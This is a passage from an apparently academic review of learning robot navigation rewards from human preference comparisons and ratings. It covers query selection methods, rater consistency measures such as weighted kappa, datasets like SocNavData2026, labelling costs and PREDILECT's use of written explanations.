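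Changing the scene can also make a pair of trajectories more informative. In one test of CRED, a delivery robot must learn how its user weighs a short route against different kinds of ground. If the map has no shortcut across grass, a user who dislikes grass and one who doesn't mind it would choose the same road, so comparing their routes would teach the robot nothing about that preference. CRED searches over simulated maps and changes the ground until the candidate rewards lead to clearly different routes.

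Tung and colleagues report that their method learned more accurate rewards from fewer queries than earlier active methods did. Participants in their user study reported lower mental workload and preferred the system. Tung and colleagues also ran the learned rewards on a four-legged robot that walked over grass and asphalt. The navigation task concerned terrain rather than pedestrians, so these results provide little evidence about how a robot should pass people.

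The approach would also take a lot of computation in a crowd. Finding the best route on a map is quick, but finding the best way to move among pedestrians may require training a new policy for each candidate reward. An adaptable policy like the one Choi and colleagues trained for a café robot could avoid this, because it can produce different driving styles without retraining.

### Choosing pairs that look different

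Another group of methods starts from the segments themselves. *VARIQuery*, which Marta, Holk and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a segment into a short list of numbers, its code, and learns to rebuild the segment from that code. Similar segments tend to get similar codes, so the distance between two codes, $\lVert z_A-z_B\rVert$, roughly measures how different the segments are.

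de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, describe VARIQuery's rule as maximising this distance. Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the approach as choosing segments from different clusters of codes. VARIQuery also takes the reward model's estimates into account when it forms a query.

This avoids near-duplicates, and the distance between codes can be computed before anyone has answered a question. But it doesn't measure which differences people care about. Two segments may have very different codes because one robot was in a narrow corridor and the other in an open hall. If both drove equally well, the user who wants the robot to keep its distance and the user who wants speed would each have to guess, and the pair would again yield zero bits.

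*CLARIFY* addresses this by also using people's answers to learn the codes, so that segments with a clear preference between them end up far apart. It can then select pairs that raters can probably tell apart. *SENIOR* (2025) also looks for pairs that are meaningful and easy to compare. Both methods serve much the same purpose as the second term in the information-gain formula, which penalises questions that would leave the rater guessing.

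The main navigation result from this line of work comes from *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to VARIQuery that uses the codes to create extra training pairs. If a rater prefers segment A to segment B, the method moves the two codes slightly towards each other and assumes that the rater would still prefer the one nearer A. One human answer can therefore label several similar pairs.

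In benchmark experiments, the extra pairs helped the fitted reward generalise without more human input. Marta and colleagues then tried the method with real users in simulated social navigation. The main risk near pedestrians is that a small change in a path can turn a close pass into a collision, which would reverse the rater's preference.

### Four robots in the same scene

EnQuery generates varied pairs directly, without searching through a pool. Many navigation policies are deterministic, so the robot always drives the same way from the same starting position. To get two different clips from such a policy, researchers usually change the scene. A rater may then have to compare a robot crossing an open floor with one squeezing past a box, and the answer partly depends on the scene.

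De Heuvel and colleagues instead trained four policies to drive differently in the same scene. Both paths in a pair have the same start, goal, obstacles and person, so only the robot's behaviour varies. The shared start and end should also reduce the influence of a clip's first and last moments, which can weigh too heavily in people's judgements.

They first trained one ordinary policy to reach its goal without collisions. Four copies of it then trained for another 25,000 steps with an extra term in the training loss. For policy $i$, with action $a_i$, that term is

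$$L_i = -\kappa\left(\frac{d}{8}+\frac{1}{4}\right)\sum_{j\neq i}(a_i-a_j)^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign encourages each policy to act differently from the other three. The factor in brackets is 1 at 6 m from the goal, 0.5 at 2 m and 0.25 at the goal itself. The policies can therefore take very different routes early on but still have to converge on the goal.

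All four policies received the same reward, which included a penalty for crossing their own path because some had started to drive in loops. With the chosen strength of the push towards variety, the four policies reached the goal in 91% of runs, compared with 94% for the original. A slightly stronger push made the success rate drop sharply.

Each simulated scene contained four box-shaped obstacles and one person between the robot's start and goal. For each query, the system removed any of the four paths with collisions or loops, then picked two of the rest at random. A simulated rater chose the path that stayed farther from the person at its closest point. The baseline method used random four-second segments from the original policy in varied scenes.

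The researchers first tested how well each reward model predicted the simulated rater's answers. EnQuery's model was more accurate with fewer than 18 queries, but the model trained on random segments was more accurate from 18 queries on.

Each model was tested on its own kind of pair, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A model that scores 80% on difficult pairs may have learned more than one that scores 90% on easy pairs. When the researchers swapped the test sets, EnQuery's model scored well on random segments, but the model trained on segments scored poorly on EnQuery's pairs. The crossover at 18 queries is therefore weaker evidence against EnQuery than it appears.

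They then retrained the original policy with a reward that weighted the learned part at 0.06 and the hand-written navigation reward at 0.94. The results are averages over ten retrained policies per method, each tested in 100 runs.

| Training | Closest approach to the person | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1.2 m | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| EnQuery, 15 queries | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
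| EnQuery, 60 queries | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Random segments, 15 queries | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Random segments, 60 queries | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

With 15 queries, EnQuery produced a larger distance than every other version, and the differences were statistically significant. But the robot ran out of time in nearly 7% of runs, probably because it took longer routes.

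The result after 60 queries is harder to explain. The simulated rater was perfectly consistent, yet four times as many answers reduced the distance from 3.2 to 2.1 m, which was less than random segments achieved with either number of queries. Part of the reason may be that the researchers kept the version of each policy with the highest success rate, not the one that kept the greatest distance. The reward model also adds up a score for every step, while the rater judged a whole path by its closest moment, so more data would not necessarily have taught the model the rater's rule.

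That rule is also unlike a human preference. The simulated rater always favored more distance, even if the robot was already 3 m away and had to take a long detour to get farther. A person standing in a hall might be happy with 1.5 m and find a 3 m detour odd.

### Evidence from real raters

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* later tested EnQuery's pairs with real people. The researchers generated 500 pairs, and 31 participants each judged 25 of them through three kinds of display. They trained one policy on the answers from each display, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.2. The closest approach to the person averaged 1.20, 1.28 and 1.33 m for these policies, compared with 1.25 m for a policy trained without preferences.

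These differences are tiny compared with the 2 m gain with the simulated rater. The method may still have worked, because real participants could care about smoothness or directness as well as distance. But the simulated result mostly shows how well EnQuery can convey one simple, extreme preference. The follow-up also had no group that judged random segments, so it can't show whether EnQuery's pairs saved people any effort.

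Two other navigation studies have the same gap. FAPL used real raters and selected pairs by uncertainty, but was not compared with a version that used random pairs. Choi and colleagues also chose their café queries actively, but their tests don't show whether random queries would have worked less well.

PrefGP, which Keselman and colleagues tested on recorded crowds, selected its queries by information gain. It performed poorly, but its linear reward may have been at fault, so the results provide little evidence about whether information gain is a good way to select queries.

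The best recent evidence with real people therefore comes from related tasks, in Merker and colleagues' work on robot arms and the studies in *CRED*. Both compare new ways of asking with earlier active methods, which is a harder test than comparing them with random pairs. The results make it plausible that well-chosen queries would also save effort when a robot moves among pedestrians, especially when each user will answer only a dozen or two, but they don't show how much.

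A direct test would give random pairs to one group of raters and selected pairs to another, with the same number of answers from each. It would also need to test both reward models on the same separate set of pairs, since a model's accuracy on the queries it chose for itself depends on how hard those queries were. Bıyık and colleagues also thinned out the test trajectories in their simulations so that the many dull ones would not dominate the score. For a robot in a corridor, this would keep hundreds of uneventful segments from hiding a mistake about the few moments when it passes close to someone.

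## How consistent are the people who judge robot trajectories?

Someone who watches a video of a robot passing a nurse in a corridor may judge it differently when they see it again ten minutes later, perhaps because they were careless or found the pass borderline. *Intra-rater consistency* is how closely one person's answers match when they see the same thing twice. Two people may also disagree because one likes plenty of room and the other hates waiting, even if each always gives the same answer. *Inter-rater agreement* is how closely different people's answers about the same trajectory match.

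A consistent rater can also have a good reason to change an answer. The rater may see a collision marked in the second video that was unmarked in the first, or learn from a caption that the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre.

A reward model fitted to pooled answers treats all these differences as noise, but they need different remedies. Repeating a question averages out slips but requires more answers, and it doesn't resolve differences in taste. Differences caused by a change of context aren't errors if the reward model receives the context as an input.

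### Measuring agreement

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement. Two raters who call almost everything "good" will match most of the time by chance. The percentage also counts "fair" versus "good" as the same level of disagreement as "bad" versus "good".

*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for both problems. Suppose two people sort trajectories into ordered classes, numbered from worst to best. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of trajectories that the first person puts in class $i$ and the second in class $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the share expected if both used each class as often as they did, but matched up only by chance. Then

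$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose the first rater calls four trajectories bad, three fair and three good, while the second calls three bad, three fair and four good. They agree on eight of the ten and differ by one class on the other two. The top of the fraction is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, the bottom is 1.42, and kappa is 0.86. If they instead agree on nine, but the first calls the tenth bad and the second calls it good, the class totals can stay the same. The top becomes 4/10 = 0.4 and kappa falls to 0.72, even though the share of matching answers has risen from 80% to 90%. *Linear* weighted kappa, which uses the distance between classes instead of its square, is 0.78 in both cases.

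The same formula measures intra-rater consistency if both sets of answers come from one person. With few repeats, a single changed answer can change kappa a lot. If someone rates one trajectory bad, two fair and two good, then changes one "good" to "bad" in the second round, kappa is 0.38 instead of 1.

### Three raters with written guidelines

In *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) asked people to score how much a robot disturbed the people in a room, from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). The raters saw still drawings from above, with parallel lines joining people who were interacting. They were free to express how they thought they would feel, but also received guidelines, such as scoring a collision with a person 0 and a robot standing in the middle of an interaction at most 20.

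Three people scored the same 522 scenes. Linear weighted kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. On 200 scenes that each person scored twice, kappa between their first and second scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. Every rater therefore agreed more closely with their own earlier answers than with anyone else's, which suggests that the raters had consistent differences of opinion as well as occasional slips.

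These results probably overstate how much people would agree about a moving robot. A still drawing doesn't show speed or sudden braking, which people might judge differently, and the guidelines settled some of the hardest questions in advance. All twelve contributors to the full dataset were middle-class residents of Spain, and three of them were researchers on the project.

### Forty-nine raters and a slider

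Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues switched from still scenes to whole trajectories for their dataset, SocNavData2026. Raters watched an overhead video, read a randomly generated description of the robot's task, and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) through "fair" (0.5) to "extremely good" (1). The researchers chose a slider over a few fixed classes because they valued sensitivity to small differences more than repeatability.

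In total, 49 people scored 6,481 trajectories. Each survey included the same 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers excluded anyone who had not answered all of them, which left 34 people, and then filtered the raters by quadratic weighted kappa:

1. They averaged the control scores of the raters whose kappa with themselves was above 0.4.
2. They dropped anyone whose kappa with themselves was below 0.1, or whose kappa with those average scores was below 0.2.

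The paper reports dropping eight people for contradicting themselves and six for judging differently from the group. That should leave 20, but 22 were kept, with 4,402 scored trajectories. The numbers would add up if two people had failed both tests, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The limits are lenient because five repeats are too few to measure anyone's consistency well, yet about a third of the 34 raters failed. The group test can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual tastes. For example, someone who always dislikes fast robots could pass the self-consistency test and still fail the comparison with the group. Agreement among the remaining 22 is therefore weak evidence of how far the public would agree.

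### Predicting one person and predicting the average

The researchers then trained a neural network, SN26, to predict the scores. It processes a trajectory step by step, with inputs that include the robot's movement, its distance from people and objects, and any collisions. The table shows how closely SN26 and some standard measures tracked human scores on 211 test trajectories. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores, and Spearman correlation compares only how they rank the trajectories.

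| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Robot reached its goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of someone | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Directness of the path | 0.11 | 0.05 |

No standard measure exceeded about 0.42 in size. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) offers one reason, which is that most measures do not capture how much the person and the robot each did to avoid a collision. A robot that makes the person do all the dodging can therefore end up with the same clearance as one that moves aside.

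SN26 has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same pool of raters and received most of these measures as inputs. A formula combining the standard measures, with weights fitted to the same scores, would have been a stronger baseline.

SN26 missed individual scores by 0.16 on average, but it missed the average scores on the control questions by only 0.05. It had not trained on those questions. The gap arises because each person's score contains a personal deviation from the group's view, and averaging cancels most of these deviations. If $b$ is the typical size of the model's own error and $s$ the typical size of a personal deviation, the expected squared errors are

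$$\text{one rater: } b^2+s^2, \qquad \text{average of } n \text{ raters: } b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The published squared errors are 0.0457 for single scores and 0.0053 for the averages. With 22 raters, this gives $s \approx 0.21$ and $b \approx 0.06$, so personal deviations account for more than 90% of the squared error on single scores. The calculation is rough because it assumes the 15 control trajectories are typical of the rest. But it suggests that even a perfect prediction of the average would miss individual scores by about as much as SN26 does. Predicting individual scores more accurately would require information about the rater.

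### When the task changes the score

Raters in SocNavData2026 judged each trajectory together with a task description, so a fast, close pass could reasonably score well for one task and badly for another. If the dataset had left out the descriptions, these differences would have looked like inconsistency.

To give SN26 this information, the researchers had a language model turn each description into ten numbers, such as how urgent the task was and how far it would justify bumping into someone. They ran the trained network on 101 simulated paths at four speeds, past one standing person, one approaching person or three standing people. They repeated this for four tasks: carrying samples of a deadly virus, looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire, checking who was in the office, and delivering fragile objects in a hospital.

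SN26 penalised the highest speed, 1.6 m/s, more for the virus samples and the fragile objects, and it gave higher scores for keeping more distance from people in those cases. During the fire, it scored the slowest robot close to zero on every path and penalised close passes less. It penalised slow driving less in the office than during the fire.

These patterns are sensible, but they are the network's predictions, and nobody asked people to score the same 101 paths. Context contributed little to overall accuracy. Removing any one of the three groups of context inputs raised the average error from 0.160 to at most 0.165, while removing the inputs on collisions or those on intrusions into personal space raised it to about 0.19. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues partly attribute context's small effect to inconsistent numbers from the language model.

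### Do raters agree on which robot is better?

People may use a scale differently and still agree on which of two robots drives better. Sutcliffe, Pineau and Tenenholtz (2015), in *Missteps in Robot Social Navigation*, tested this with eight experienced roboticists, who each compared 70 pairs of videos. In the videos, a person drove a powered wheelchair along a hallway past three actors, driving differently each time.

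Excluding the few answers of "no significant difference", the more popular video in each pair received 77.4% of the votes on average. This is less agreement than it sounds, because the more popular video would still average about 64% if eight people voted at random. The researchers concluded that the experts had no clear consensus on good behaviour.

They also fitted a formula based on turning speed, turning acceleration and distance to people, which predicted 72.5% of the votes. Because the formula ignores who is voting, it could have predicted at most 77.4%, by choosing the more popular video every time.

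Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, found clearer differences with more raters. They recorded a physical robot among people in eight laboratory scenarios, with three controller settings in each, for 24 runs in total. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the runs. They scored each run from 1 to 5 for friendliness, smoothness, how well the robot avoided collisions in advance and, in all but one scenario, unobtrusiveness.

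In all eight scenarios, the scores differed between the three runs by more than chance would explain. They also differed significantly between the runs that the researchers expected to be the most and least considerate. The evidence was weakest in "Narrow Turn", where the robot makes a blind U-turn as a person appears from behind the corner. The p-value for that comparison was 0.004, compared with less than 0.001 in the other seven scenarios. The researchers infer that people judged this harder scene slightly less consistently.

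This inference is uncertain because a p-value depends on how different the robots were and how many people took part, as well as on how much the raters agreed. With 70 raters, a simple test of a 50–20 split would give a p-value below 0.001, even though two in seven raters preferred the other robot. The study shows convincingly that a large group can tell these controllers apart, but not that any two members of the group would usually agree.

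Some disagreements between raters are about what happened rather than which behaviour is better. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed people 2.5-second sequences from recordings of a robot in crowds and asked what was happening, such as whether the robot and a pedestrian were reacting to each other. At least five people answered about each scene, and they commonly disagreed. Two raters who want the same behaviour may therefore score a robot differently because only one of them thinks it made the pedestrian step aside.

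### Watching a robot and being near it

Observers can also agree with one another yet be wrong about the person in the encounter. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people wear a headset and follow a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot sometimes guided them properly, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes drove the wrong way. The simulation paused at intervals so they could rate how competent the robot was, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

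The researchers then recruited 100 people online to guess these scores from eight-second clips. Some saw a moving map of the robot and everyone near it, some saw an animated version of the follower's face, and some saw both. A correct guess earned a small bonus.

When observers saw both the map and the face, their guesses about competence were off by 0.99 points on average, and 42% were exactly right. The average error was 1.03 points with the map alone. With the face alone it was 1.74, no better than random guessing. The observers still agreed moderately well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement among raters and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.67 for competence, 0.68 for intentions and 0.54 for surprise.

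Good agreement among people watching a screen therefore doesn't prove that they know how the encounter felt. The figure for surprise may also be low because the question was ambiguous. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), which uses the same data, leaves out surprise because it can be good or bad depending on the context.

Observers did better when they only had to separate poor scores from the rest. Their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.64 to 0.69 on the three questions, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 for the exact score. Part of this gain comes from having two options instead of five, which makes guessing easier. A program trained on the followers' scores usually did somewhat better than the observers, with an average error of 0.82 for competence.

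Zhang and colleagues also had 45 passers-by follow a physical robot at Yale University. A program trained on their ratings separated poor ratings from the rest with F1 scores of about 0.6, although results varied widely between people.

Some events are barely visible on a recording. In an experiment from *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, by Pirk, Lee and colleagues, a robot drove onto a participant's foot at a blind corner. An outside observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on. The FAPL tests also suggested that distant observers miss some discomfort.

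People who judge a robot in person are not perfectly consistent either. Pirk and colleagues ran one scenario 90 times with the same participant, in three sets, and the overall average stayed between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 5. They took this as a sign of reliability. But when the participant was asked whether the robot had nearly collided with them, the average answers for the three sets were 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. Only a recording can show exactly the same behaviour twice, and the robot did not drive identically each time, so either its driving or the participant's standards may have changed.

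### How the question shapes the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that human judgements are more like survey answers than readings of a fixed inner preference. They tested this with the grid delivery game from Knox and colleagues' work on regret, again asking people to compare short paths.

In one experiment, one group saw each path's partial return (the reward collected along it) and another saw its regret (how far it fell short of the best decisions). Although nobody told the two groups, of 39 and 43 people, to use these numbers, their judgments followed the number they saw significantly more closely than did those of 42 people who saw neither.

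The running totals shown beside the simulated café robots may have swayed Choi and colleagues' raters in the same way. Leaving information out may also affect people's judgments, as with the unmarked collisions in the SortCMA study.

Another experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, though the effect was small. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly.

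In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider both the reward along the path and where the path left the vehicle. The wording instead shifted people's answers significantly towards regret.

A grid game with known rewards is far simpler than a corridor full of people, and these groups were small. Still, if a navigation study asks only which robot was "better", one rater may judge the robot's decisions and another the result, even if they have the same tastes. A clearer question, such as "Which robot would you rather walk past?", would remove some of this ambiguity but measure something narrower.

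### Is comparing more reliable than rating?

Advocates of pairwise comparison often say that it is easier than rating, on which the evidence conflicts, and that it gives more consistent answers.

The best argument for the reliability of comparisons is that people don't need to share a scale. In *SocNav1*, two of the three raters gave extreme scores more often than the third, but all three scored about 320 of the 500 scenes above 50. Some of their disagreement was therefore about how to use the slider, and comparisons would have removed that part.

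People comparing trajectories can still disagree about what good driving is, as the split among the eight roboticists shows. The difficulty of a comparison also depends on the pair. Almost anyone can choose between a smooth pass and a crash, but active query selection often favours pairs whose answer is hard to predict. Comparisons could therefore look more reliable in a study that uses easy pairs than in one that uses close pairs.

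A single question may be enough for ratings. In *Software-hardware Integration and Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation*, Okunevich, Hilaire and colleagues (2022) had people carry boxes across a small room while a robot drove nearby. Participants scored the robot's general behaviour from 1 ("I do not accept") to 5 ("I accept"), and these scores correlated with their answers to 12 questions from a standard questionnaire. Some correlation is unsurprising because the same people answered both, but the result supports using a short rating when time is limited.

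Researchers can also turn each person's ratings into comparisons, which removes the effect of that person's general strictness. If a strict rater gives two trajectories 0.5 and 0.3 and a generous one gives them 0.9 and 0.7, both have ranked them in the same order. Twenty ratings from one person imply an order for up to 190 pairs, but these pairs provide less information than 190 separate answers because they reuse the same ratings. The original ratings remain available for judging absolute quality.

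None of these studies settles which format is more reliable. *SocNav1* reports kappas for still scenes and the roboticists' study reports majorities for pairs of videos, so their figures cannot be compared. Keselman and colleagues collected both ratings and rankings from the same people, but changed the videos between the two. A fair test would have each person judge the same clips in both formats, then repeat both after a delay. Researchers would then check which format's answers better predicted the person's choices on new pairs.

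### The same fitted reward from different raters

Suppose that raters compare a slow, wide pass (A) with a fast, close one (B), and that A wins 60 of 100 answers. The Bradley–Terry loss for these answers is lowest when the model predicts A with probability 0.6, which requires

$$\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

These answers could come from 60 people who would always choose A and 40 who would always choose B, or from one person who saw the pair 100 times and chose A 60 times. The fitted difference is 0.41 in both cases.

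The single rater finds the two passes nearly equally good, so the robot can use whichever is more convenient, but in the divided group either choice goes against what many people firmly want. The fitted reward also makes these people's preferences look weak, so a small gain elsewhere, such as saving a second, could outweigh them.

Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. The firm raters would give the same answer both times. Someone who chooses A at random 60% of the time would repeat their answer with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$.

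Even when no question is repeated, knowing who gave each answer helps distinguish differences in taste from random mistakes. If the same 40 people choose the faster robot in one pair after another, they probably share a preference. A dataset therefore needs to record who each rater is and which questions were repeated. SocNavData2026 keeps a separate file for each completed questionnaire, with the rater's age, gender and country.

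### Is an average taste a norm?

Averaging works well for some disagreements. If half the raters want 1 m of clearance and half want 1.4 m, a robot that leaves 1.2 m will probably bother few of them.

Averaging raters' preferences works badly for conventions. Suppose half the raters expect a robot to pass on the right and half expect it to pass on the left. The average reward is the same for both sides, so a robot trained on it may pass on the right in one encounter and on the left in the next, which suits neither group. A fixed rule is better here because people benefit from a convention only when everyone follows the same one.

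Averaging comparisons across people can also hide a minority's serious objection. Say 80 people rate a fast pass 0.8 and a slow one 0.7, while 20 people, perhaps unsteady on their feet, rate the fast pass 0.1 and the slow one 0.7. If they compare the two directly, the fast pass wins 80% of the votes, for a fitted lead of 1.39. The slow pass has the higher average rating, 0.70 to 0.66, because ratings reflect how strongly the minority objects. But ratings also give extra weight to anyone who exaggerates.

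Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work on language models which found that combining divergent judgements may be unstable and unfair. Removing raters whose judgements differ from the group's, as in SocNavData2026, could make these problems worse by excluding some of the people with the most to lose.

One alternative is to learn each user's preferences separately. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) trained a controller on each person's demonstrations, and participants felt that the physical robot mostly reflected their preferences. This suits a robot that shares a home with one person. A hospital robot meets strangers, often several at once, and can't satisfy everyone in a group if they prefer different speeds.

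In that case, someone has to decide how much weight to give the minority's discomfort. The hospital could, for example, set a speed and a minimum distance that nearly all raters accept, then use the average score to choose among the remaining behaviours. It would need the full spread of scores for each behaviour.

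## How many judgements are needed, and can rules or AI models supply them?

Learning how a wide range of people feel about each behaviour requires many judgements, and each one takes someone's time. Researchers have used anything from six comparisons per person to more than a million in total. The table lists the main studies roughly in order of size. In one of them, *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) asked people to compare clips and explain their choices.

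| Study | Labels | Who gave them | What the labels determined | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | 6 comparisons per person and task | People | Weights for features of a route | Features chosen in advance |
| *EnQuery* | 15 or 60 comparisons | Program | A preference for distance | Trained policy, hand-written reward |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 comparisons | 5 people | Seven settings | Adaptable policy |
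| Keselman and colleagues | Up to about 400 comparisons per scene | The researchers, with a formula for some close calls | Twelve planner parameters | Working planner |
| Holk and colleagues | 400 comparisons, many with a written reason | 20 people | Reward model | Trained policy, built-in repulsion from people |
| Wang and colleagues, FAPL | 1,500 comparisons | 10 people | Whole reward | 500 demonstrations, free exploration |
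| Chen and colleagues, SPLC | 2,000 comparisons | Program | Whole reward | 500,000 recorded steps |
| Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues | 4,402 ratings | 22 people | A score for whole trajectories | Standard measures as inputs |
| *NaviSTAR* | 5,000 comparisons | More than 10 people | Whole reward | As for FAPL |
| Seneviratne and colleagues, HALO | Five yes-or-no answers on each of about 140,000 frames | People, number not given | Reward from camera images | The operator's recorded actions |
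| *CHOP* | 1.13 million comparisons | 8 people | Reward from camera images | Recorded paths |
| He and colleagues | Takeovers, from about 2 hours of data per robot | Human supervisors | The policy itself | Policy trained on recordings |

The number of labels needed depends partly on how much there is to learn, so the study with the fewest labels does not necessarily have the best method. Choi and colleagues had to choose only seven numbers for a robot that could already drive, while FAPL's raters had to teach a robot nearly everything. In Tung and colleagues' study, six comparisons were enough to be useful because the reward had only a few weights.

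Most of these totals also show how many labels researchers collected, not the smallest number that would have worked. To find that number, they would have to train the same robot on 100, 200, 400 and more labels and see where the improvement levels off. *EnQuery* compared 15 answers with 60, but the answers came from a simulated rater, and the robot kept less distance after 60.

Overlap between judgements also inflates the largest totals. In *CHOP*, for example, the four paths on an image can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the six answers about them carry at most 4.6 bits of information if they are consistent.

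### What the labels cost in time and money

FAPL's 1,500 comparisons between two 15-second segments add up to 12.5 hours of footage, or 75 minutes for each of the ten raters, not counting time to think or replay clips. If *NaviSTAR* used clips of the same length, its 5,000 comparisons would take almost 42 hours to watch. Still images are quicker to view, but *CHOP* had 187,920 of them. At ten seconds per image, its annotators would have needed 522 hours.

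Holk and colleagues paid online participants about $10 an hour for a 25-minute session with 20 comparisons. That is about 21 cents per comparison, including time for the tutorial and a short survey. At that rate, a dataset the size of FAPL's would cost about $310 in wages, a small expense for a robotics laboratory.

Human labels become an obstacle when someone needs far more of them, or needs them repeatedly while the robot trains. Personalisation is harder still, because if a hospital wants a robot to learn one nurse's preferences, hiring more raters won't provide more labels from that nurse.

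### How many answers do mistakes waste?

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and mistakes reduce that amount. If a rater gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, each answer carries at most

$$1-h(\varepsilon)$$

bits, where $h$ is the same binary entropy that query selection uses. With 10% of answers wrong, $h$ is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. A rater who makes this many mistakes must therefore answer at least 1/0.53, or 1.9, times as many questions as a perfect rater.

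The last column of the table applies this to a robot that must identify one of 1,000 equally plausible rewards, which takes about 10 bits of information.

| Wrong answers | Most information per answer | Answers needed, compared with a perfect rater | Answers needed to find one reward in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 times | 53 |
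| 40% | 0.03 bits | 34 times | 343 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that every pair splits the remaining candidates evenly, while real pairs are often nearly useless. Going from 10% to 25% wrong answers nearly triples the minimum number of questions, so a clearer video or a better-worded question may save more effort than recruiting extra raters.

Repeating a question is an inefficient way to remove mistakes. If a rater is wrong 10% of the time and answers a question three times independently, the majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But that majority answer provides only 0.82 bits of information, while three well-chosen different questions could provide up to 1.59. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent the rater is.

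The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. If every rater misses the same unmarked collision, collecting more answers only repeats the error. Rules and AI models are especially prone to this kind of mistake. A program that applies a fixed rule is consistent, but if the rule is wrong, it can make the same mistake 2,000 times.

### Asking people to explain their choice

A rater who prefers clip B to clip A may still dislike something in B. In an example from Holk and colleagues, a person chooses B but adds that the robot needlessly came too close to a group of people. An ordinary comparison would give the close approach credit along with everything else in the clip. PREDILECT lets people write down such reasons and uses them to locate the moments that mattered:

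1. A person picks one of two clips and can type a reason.
2. GPT-4 receives the text, a short description of the robot's task, and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature that the person mentioned, it reports whether they liked what the robot did and whether the value was high or low.
3. A program searches the preferred clip for the short stretch where that feature was highest or lowest, and marks the stretch as good or bad.
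4. The reward model learns from the comparison and from the marked stretches.

If someone writes that the robot stayed further from people and moved more slowly, GPT-4 can return "distance to people, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low". The program then marks the moment when the robot was furthest from people and the moment when it was slowest.

For a marked stretch $h$ that ends at step $j$, let

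$$G(h)=\sum_{l=0}^{n}\lambda^l\,\hat r(s_{j-l},a_{j-l})$$

be the predicted reward in that stretch, with earlier steps counting for less. The training loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{comparisons}}-\alpha_+\,\mathbb E[G(h^+)]+\alpha_-\,\mathbb E[G(h^-)].$$

Lowering this loss raises the reward for good stretches $h^+$ and lowers it for bad ones $h^-$, while the weights $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ set how much the explanations count. (The paper prints the last two signs the other way round, which would have the opposite effect with positive weights, but its text describes the aim given here.)

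Holk and colleagues first tried this on two standard simulated tasks, a reaching arm and a running "cheetah", with a simulated rater that gave wrong preferences 10% of the time. The robots learned faster from 200 explained comparisons than from 400 unexplained ones. The explanations were less effective without the comparisons. On the cheetah task, PREDILECT reached a final reward of 2,378, while training on the marked stretches alone reached only 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400.

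Halving the number of questions is probably an optimistic estimate. The simulated rater's explanations referred to the cheetah's forward speed and the arm's distance from its target, which are the main components of the true rewards in those tasks. People watching a robot in a corridor usually can't name the right formula so exactly.

### The social navigation study

For the test with human participants, Holk and colleagues built a simulated scene in which a Pepper robot had to pass three people and collect a star. A social-force controller already pushed the robot away from people, and the policy could strengthen or weaken that push. The researchers recruited 43 participants on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check, leaving 20 in each group.

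Participants imagined themselves as the people in the scene. They judged 20 pairs of videos by how comfortable they would feel and how well the robot pursued its goal. One group only chose between the videos, while the PREDILECT group could also type a reason with the chosen video still on the screen. Both groups started from the same pairs, and each gave 400 answers. Participants expressed no preference about 14% of the time. The PREDILECT group gave reasons for 61% of their preferences, which suggests roughly 210 written reasons.

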